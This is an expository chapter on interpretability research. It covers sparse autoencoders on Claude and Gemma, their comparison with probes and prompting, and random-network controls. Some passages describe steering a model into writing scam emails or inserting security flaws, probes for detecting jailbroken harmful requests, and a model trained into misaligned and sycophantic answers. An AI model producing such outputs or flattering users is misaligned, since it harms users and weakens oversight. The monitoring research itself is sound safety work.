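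After training, a feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They can then check the label by asking a model to predict, from the label alone, how strongly the feature will respond to other texts. A good score suggests that the concept is present when the feature is strongly active. Showing that the feature is active whenever the concept is present is harder, and Templeton and colleagues report that they had trouble measuring this.

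Low reconstruction error shows that the features together keep most of the information in the activations. It doesn't show that any single feature matches a concept the model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), give an extreme example. An SAE could use a few thousand uninterpretable features to rebuild the whole activation and devote all its other features to particular pairs of words. It would have almost no reconstruction error and an excellent average score for its labels, but the features doing the work would mean nothing to a reader. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with, so the loss can only be a proxy. (SAEs trained on random networks, which belong to the next case, make the same problem more vivid.)

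### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic had already found interpretable features in a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or word fragment), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million that were active.

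Many of the live features looked abstract. One responded to errors in code in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Others responded to secrecy, flattery or biological weapons. The most famous responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

To test whether these features influenced Claude, the team changed them while the model ran. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the error back and let the model continue. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features could make it write a scam email or insert a security flaw into code. Anthropic also used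 the bridge feature to make a chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, that kept mentioning the bridge.

The paper does include some baselines. The team found 100 random features considerably easier to interpret than 100 of the model's neurons. For a few case studies, they also used a quick method to build directions, subtracting the activations for examples without a concept from those for one or more examples with it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The team cautioned that this might not amount to a practical advantage for the features, because they had built the directions from so few examples.

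They also acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering. A user who wants a chatbot to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask it to. The team didn't need that comparison for their main aim, which was to show that a feature has the effect its label predicts, but a reader would need it to conclude that SAEs are a good way to control or monitor a model. The team also gave a reason to doubt that the list of features was complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

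### Predictions and doubts in 2024

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic's next SAE paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what it would do. He gave 99% to people looking at features and finding them coherent, 95% to the team steering with hand-picked features, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. He gave the other seven between 5% and 25%, and for several of them he specified a baseline. Fine-tuning through an SAE would have to outperform LoRA, a standard low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. An SAE used to detect anomalies would have to do better than an autoencoder without the sparsity. Using an SAE to remove a harmful behaviour would have to compete with screening the training data.

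Casper scored his predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024), on the day Anthropic's paper came out. He judged that Anthropic had done the first three things and none of the other seven. He gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each thing it did that he had predicted with probability $p$, and $-p$ points for each thing it did not do. The three successes added $0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26$ and the seven failures subtracted 1, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

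His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected between three and four successes and saw three. That is a small shortfall, particularly for someone grading his own predictions, and no single paper could have done everything on the list. Which predictions failed matters more than the total. The paper contained the demonstrations he expected but no practical task on which an SAE beat a serious competitor.

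Casper also blamed Anthropic's presentation of its interpretability work for a viral claim that the problem was as good as solved. A commenter pointed to letters in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British parliament and the US president something similar. Other commenters objected that Anthropic's researchers had clearly said otherwise and that the firm was responsible for its own letters. Casper agreed that this was basically fair but still thought claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed. One reader defended the paper's priorities, arguing that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not an experiment on a model of that size.

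Traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025. This result adds little evidence, because a "yes" required at least five of the seven accomplishments Casper had thought unlikely.

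In August 2024 Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, said that the field had converged on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) prematurely. Five months later he co-authored the first large test of SAEs against simpler methods.

### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include it in an answer. They used Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on these models. Every concept therefore had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it.

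For each concept, the team built a training set of 144 texts. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were Gemma's ordinary answers. The test set also contained harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

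To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. A model that talks only about the bridge would score 0 because it no longer follows the instruction.

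| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

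The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. It takes only a few lines of code, but it was the best detector and beat the SAE at steering for about 60% of the concepts. Prompting, which needs no access to activations, steered far better than either. The SAE steered better than some simple methods, including the linear probe, so it did not lose to every baseline.

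The two SAE rows suggest why detection went badly. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. A suitable feature usually existed, but the label pointed to the wrong one. The team acknowledged that poor automatic labels partly explained the SAEs' results. But better selection made no difference to steering, so bad labels may not be the whole explanation there.

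The word counter's score of 0.914 is a reason to be cautious about the detection test. As in the invented example of harmful requests, a method that used nothing from inside the model did nearly as well as the best one. Many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary. Most of the texts with a concept came from GPT-4o mini and many of those without it came from Gemma, so a trained method could score somewhat better by learning which model wrote a text. The steering results don't have this problem, and they are the stronger evidence against SAEs.

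### Probing in difficult conditions

With plenty of clean, labelled data, an ordinary linear probe should be hard to beat, because a probe trained on SAE features can't use the information that the SAE loses from the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage. With very few examples, or many wrong labels, a probe that can use any pattern in thousands of numbers may learn the wrong one, so a probe restricted to a few meaningful features might be safer.

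The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

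Kantamneni and colleagues also guarded against mistaking luck for a real advantage. With many SAE probes to choose from, one will beat the baseline on some test set by chance, and a researcher who reports the best one will find a false advantage. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the final score.

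In ordinary conditions, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, and the procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks. The team then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the balance between the classes from 5% to 95%. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels and, separately, tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language. Validation data would have been misleading in these two conditions, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

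A feature with a readable label can still be a poor detector. In a test of recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature with a fitting label scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English words but not the French ones. A reader who saw only the label would probably have assumed that the feature represented the idea of a living room. Another feature identified Italian places with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

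The team also looked for advantages outside this comparison, and several times thought they had found one. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

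Something similar happened with faulty datasets. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and where it conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, the labels were often wrong. A panel of three language models judged about 25% of the dataset's labels to be wrong. The team later found that a logistic regression baseline flagged many of the same sentences. In another dataset, a feature that responded to punctuation revealed that AI-written text usually ended in a full stop and human text in a space. The team could also find this with the baseline, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what it responded to most.

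Kantamneni and colleagues admit that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs "were later overturned when proper baselines were considered". The single SAE feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled. Finding the problems was also more convenient with SAEs, because public tools already describe each feature. But if the team had stopped at the 19.6%, they would have published a positive result, and nothing in their data would have looked wrong.

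### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test on detecting requests with harmful intent, a task of more direct use to an AI company. (Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on the 113 tasks, so the two negative results are not fully independent.) The team wanted to know whether a detector would still work when users disguised requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected a probe based on a few SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to learn irrelevant quirks of the training data.

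The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters, so that a detector could not rely only on spotting alarming words. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that the public SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

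In a further experiment, they trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The information the SAE had discarded mattered mainly on unfamiliar data, so a low reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem.

One weakness of the design was that the baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best tie with it. In hindsight, the team also doubted whether even a perfect SAE should win, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. They did find SAEs helpful for cleaning the data. A feature for question marks had separated the two classes suspiciously well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing this clue probably also improved the linear probe that went on to beat the SAE.

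Smith and colleagues announced that they would give SAE research lower priority. They called their own result "disheartening" but not enough by itself to make them change direction. They gave more weight to the fact that several teams had found few convincing cases of SAEs beating baselines at steering, probing or removing knowledge from a model. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they expected to keep using SAEs as one tool among others. Potts has criticised the way the field then abandoned SAEs.

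### Do strong baselines count against SAEs or against interpretability?

In the comments under the DeepMind post, researchers argued about exactly what the baselines had beaten. Some of the winning baselines, such as prompting, don't use a model's internals. One participant agreed that such methods are often good enough today for explaining why a model did something, but thought this might not last as models change. They recommended getting excited about interpretability only where strong baselines fail.

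The results have different implications depending on which baseline won. Prompting's lead on AxBench counts against every method that steers by changing activations, including the team's own ReFT-r1. Difference in means and linear probes also use activations, so their better results count against SAEs in particular. The DeepMind result is of this second kind, and it is good news for interpretability more broadly, since a simple probe on a model's activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly.

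Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who took part in the discussion, said that many people had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, which they could search for dangerous ones. He agreed that those people had good reason to change their minds. He had always expected something rougher, and he thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases where no available data can isolate the behaviour of interest. For example, he and his colleagues had taken a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, and used SAE features to remove the influence of gender without any data that separated the two. In a footnote, he conceded that a simple technique based on deleting tokens also did well on that task, which made him less confident that the SAE method would work on harder ones.

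Another commenter argued that the task favoured linear probes. If the experimenter defines "harmful intent" and supplies clean labels, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool, and an SAE can only do worse. The SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which would predict the model's behaviour better but match the labels less closely. The commenter suggested using SAEs to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. None of the three comparisons tested this.

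### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, developed this objection into a general rule. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher starts with a concept and uses a method to detect it or steer with it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to problems where the researcher doesn't know the concept and uses the method to look for candidates. An example is finding out why some news headlines attract more readers than others. A linear probe can predict which headlines will do well, but it doesn't produce a list of possible reasons.

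They also explain why errors should matter less when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. An SAE feature that misses some of the texts it should respond to is a bad detector, but it may still be a useful source of hypotheses, because the researcher can check afterwards whether, for example, headlines about protests get more readers.

Their main evidence is an earlier study in which an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model and topic modelling, and human raters found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful. The study makes a real comparison with baselines, but the same five people wrote both papers. They also cite Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming verse, in which features from a method closely related to the SAE suggested that the model had chosen the word "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with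 it. The researchers then confirmed this by intervening on the model.

The distinction fits the results available in mid-2025, which is expected because it was devised to explain them. Kantamneni and colleagues' work with faulty datasets is a partial counterexample. They were looking for problems they had not anticipated and found them first with SAEs, but they could then find them with ordinary probes too. Peng and colleagues may still be right about which method a researcher should try first.

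OpenAI has used SAEs for a task of this type. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then begun to misbehave in unrelated ways. They wanted to find the features responsible. Testing each of about two million features separately would have cost too much, so they estimated its influence on a given answer with

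$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ measures how a small change in the activation would alter the loss, which is low when the answer is likely. The product is large when the feature is unusually active and pushes the model towards that answer. For 35 pairs of bad and acceptable answers to the same prompts, they calculated how much more each feature contributed to the bad answer than to the acceptable one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

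They then steered with each of these features and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Many of the features could make a misaligned model behave better or an aligned one behave worse. The strongest, which they named "provocative" because it produced aggressive and extreme language, increased misalignment by 53%. In a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, the same feature was again the strongest. Nobody had specified provocative language as something to look for, so this is discovery in the sense Peng and colleagues meant.

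Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their way of selecting features with an older one, and compared the effects of the selected features with those of random features. They did not test the obvious method without an SAE, which is to take the difference in means between activations for bad and acceptable answers. That method had beaten SAEs on AxBench and would have taken minutes to compute from the same data. The resulting direction might have steered just as well. It would not have come with a label such as "provocative", although a researcher could look at the texts that activate it most, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe.

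### A partial rebuttal on AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen made the most direct reply in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They suspected that SAEs had steered badly on AxBench because of how people had selected and labelled the features. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched that pattern. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

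They then steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with these features and scored its answers using AxBench's ratings. On several forums, the average score was about level with the one AxBench had reported for LoRA and far above the one it had reported for SAEs. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with the "alcohol" feature answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. The judge could be harsh, giving 0 for the concept to a biography in which Walt Disney grew up among finches and sparrows, although the feature's label was ornithology.

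These results show that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used 500 concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Theirs were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Wu and colleagues also started with a concept and needed a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs of features and concepts that matched best. Someone who needs to steer a model away from a particular behaviour needs a feature for that behaviour, so good features for other concepts don't help.

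Some of their other checks are reassuring. They tuned the procedure by hand on seven forums and one layer, and it also worked on the remaining forums and a second layer. Dropping the filter for features with little effect on the output made only a modest difference, so matching a feature to human tags was often enough to find one that influenced the model in the expected way. Their choice of a separate steering strength for each feature is unlikely to explain the improvement. They describe AxBench as having used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

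The paper claims in its subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the text describes the work as only a partial rebuttal and reports that prompting still scored higher overall. The procedure also failed to steer Llama 3.1, the only other model tested. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is correct.

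### Which claims still hold

Templeton and colleagues' central results have not been overturned. Researchers can train SAEs on a large commercial model, and at least some of the features change its behaviour in ways that match their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen strengthen the evidence for the second result, since they used human tags and a different model.

The later work narrowed the claim that many readers took from the paper, that SAEs are a generally better way to detect and control what a model is thinking about. For detecting a known concept with labelled examples, a linear probe takes less compute and usually works better. For steering towards a known concept, prompting is better where it is an option, and an SAE is worth considering mainly when someone has already verified a suitable feature. A complete inventory of a model's concepts looks much less likely than it did in 2024. Smith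 and colleagues consider current SAEs far from that goal and doubt that a single correct inventory exists.

Researchers don't yet know whether SAEs are the best tool for discovering unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues' evidence favours SAEs, but few researchers comparing the methods have put as much effort into the alternatives as into the SAE. It is also unclear how far the negative results extend to the largest models, because all three comparisons used public SAEs on models with at most 9 billion parameters. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparisons on the SAEs that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

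## Testing interpretability methods on untrained networks

Comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods can show whether SAEs are useful, but not whether their features reflect anything the model learned. To test that, researchers use a random-weights control, which applies the same method to an untrained network. If the explanations still look good, then good-looking explanations of the trained model are not evidence that it learned those features.

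A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time, and its layers scramble what they receive but preserve much of the information. A method can therefore pick up patterns in the text or images that the network never learned.

### Saliency maps that hardly changed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this control on a popular family of tools for image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's score for an answer such as "bird". Guided backpropagation does nearly the same calculation, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers.

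A two-input network shows why random weights are a fair test. If its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. If a method produces the same map after the weights change, that map can't reflect what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. At each step, they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

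The plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network instead of individual pixels. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it and GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. The bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, but when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the image, so the bird's outline shows regardless of the weights.

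The team also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like the maps that had failed. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), used this as a case study in how people can accept an attractive picture in place of evidence. People notice edges, so a map that highlights them looks sensible whatever the network is doing. Morcos and Leavitt complained that such methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear", and noted that researchers had already applied saliency maps to medical images. They also cited two experiments in which people tried to predict a network's answers. Seeing the maps did not help in one experiment and helped only slightly in the other.

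*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the task. In a photograph of a single bird, a good explanation and an edge detector may both highlight the bird, so similar maps from trained and random networks are hard to interpret. The study instead used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different from a random network's maps. The 2018 finding that guided backpropagation fails is therefore in dispute. The original test also did not discredit saliency maps as a whole, since the plain gradient and GradCAM passed it.

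### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to SAEs. It compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with three random versions of each. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first random version had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

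They also included a version meant to fail. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

For each SAE, the team sampled 100 features and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B label them in the usual way. The team then gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked and had it predict, using only the label, whether those tokens had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level, as in AxBench's detection test.

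On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise version stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also often similar. However, random versions of the smallest models had relatively low label scores.

The features themselves differed in a way that these scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

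$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, it rose in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so most of their features responded to one or a few tokens. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature is easy to predict from a good label, which need only name the token. (Llama's label for this one was about people and entities with authority, so the labelling was not always good either.) Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

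An invented example shows how average scores can hide differences between a trained network and a random one. Suppose half the trained network's features respond to single words and score 0.9, and the other half respond to abstract ideas and score 0.8. In the random network, 80% of features respond to single words and score 0.9, and the rest respond to no clear pattern and score 0.65. Both networks average 0.85, although only the trained one has features that respond to abstract ideas.

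Heap and colleagues suggested why a random network might have readable features at all. If an activation $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, as SAEs assume, then $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which features are active and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE could find the new directions as well as the old ones. Text is already sparse in this sense, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the data even sparser in small experiments. The team left open which effect matters more in a full language model.

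They concluded that a high average label score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, although people often infer this from the score. They explicitly did not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The result leaves open how good the features are. Judging that requires a measurement that differs between trained and random networks, such as entropy, though the team called its entropy measurement preliminary.

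### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead, much as Roger had tested CCS with random probes. In one version, the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that decide when each feature is active stayed random. In a looser version, the rebuilding directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The rest of each SAE was trained as usual.

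These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on classification tasks that used a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. The gap was somewhat wider for rebuilding activations, where they scored 0.79 against 0.85.

At least one of these "random" baselines is only partly random. The headline scores appear to come from the looser version, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the looser SAE had plenty of room to learn. The stricter versions also remained competitive, but one half of each was still trained.

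The same paper provides more direct evidence about the method, using artificial data in which the correct features were known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which Heap and colleagues had mostly used, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the correct features, but how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

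In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. Chanin checked, among other things, whether a metric gave the same SAE a similar score when rerun and whether it distinguished SAEs at different stages of training.

### Dead salmon and a statistical test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and the researchers had tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will look meaningful.

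In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

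The comparison with the salmon is loose, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, while a BERT with random weights still receives the words of each review. Averaging its activations over a sentence probably gives something close to a scrambled word count, and a probe can learn from this that "awful" usually means a bad review. The probe's accuracy is then real, but it would be a mistake to credit it to BERT's training.

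Méloux and colleagues propose a test for that mistake. A researcher applies the method to the trained model and records a score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on $B$ random versions of the model and counts how many score at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. This test is stricter than comparing a probe with guessing, because a probe on a random network can also beat guessing by using the words in the input.

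The team tried this on BERT, comparing the trained model with 20 versions that had random weights. Probes predicting whether film reviews were positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better on the trained model only at its middle layers.

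With 20 random networks, though, $\hat{p}$ can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. At the usual 5% threshold, a layer passes only if it beats all 20, since even one tie raises $\hat{p}$ to about 0.095. BERT's later layers did show a growing advantage over the random networks on film reviews, so a larger sample might have changed that result. The salmon study's lesson about correcting for multiple tests also applies. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests requires a $\hat{p}$ of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. With 20, even the middle layers could not have met the corrected threshold.

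Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network "a very low bar". They are more worried that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained model. If a network has two pathways and either can produce a behaviour alone, one researcher may isolate the first and another the second, and both will seem to have found the mechanism. Comparing the model with random networks would not show which explanation is right.

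### Reading the critique too strongly

Heap and colleagues first released their paper in January 2025 under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Many readers online took it as a verdict on SAEs and compared SAEs to the dead salmon. One forum user asked how much to change their mind, since it seemed unlikely that so many talented researchers had been mistaken.

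Several people who worked on interpretability replied that the control was not new. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's first paper on SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already trained one on a random version of their one-layer model, which they made by shuffling the trained model's weights within each matrix. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical documents, and the team could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone could explain, and they published the random features so that readers could judge for themselves.

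They also made an argument that does not depend on how readable a feature's activity is. An SAE learns only from activations at one point in the model, not from what the rest of the model does with them. If a feature's effects on the output also match its label, patterns in the input text are not enough to explain the match. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and it also made base64 characters more likely to come next. Across all the features, Claude used the labels to identify which tokens a feature would make more likely and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 50% for guessing. A similar test of outputs would probably also have distinguished Heap and colleagues' trained models from their random ones, since a random network's predictions are very poor whatever its features look like.

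Despite the replies, the 2025 paper added new evidence. Anthropic had tested a one-layer model, while Heap and colleagues tested many layers in much larger models and found that the gap in label scores shrank as the models grew. The earlier result was also less clear-cut than it sounds. A forum commenter recalled that automated scores were similar with and without random weights, and that the trained model scored higher once the team accounted for single-token features. The commenter also recalled that two SAEs trained on the same model from different starting points had an average similarity above 0.95, compared with below 0.3 when one of the two came from a random model.

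Other replies were weaker. One researcher pointed to a feature that tracked a token's position in the text and asserted, without citing an experiment, that an SAE would not find such a feature in a random network. But a random network that receives position information with its input might well have one. Another researcher was willing to bet that features from random networks would be much worse on inspection, which is a plausible guess but not evidence.

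The title of the ICLR 2026 version refers to the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments support. A student could have found the main limitation without the new title. The current version prints nine sample features from random networks, and a reader can notice within a few minutes that each responds to a single token. The three features from the trained model make SAEs look worse than the replies might suggest. One responds only to "security", one mostly to "development", and the third to a mixture of punctuation and code fragments that its label hardly explains.

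This makes the case useful for teaching students to judge a critique. Students who have just learned to look for missing controls may too readily believe a paper that includes one. A teacher could show them the first title and the overlapping scores, then ask what else they would measure before giving up on SAEs. A student who answers only that the control failed is repeating the mistake of trusting a single score. A better answer would propose checking whether the features respond to more than single words, or whether they affect the model's output in the way their labels predict.

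## Locating facts in a model and editing them

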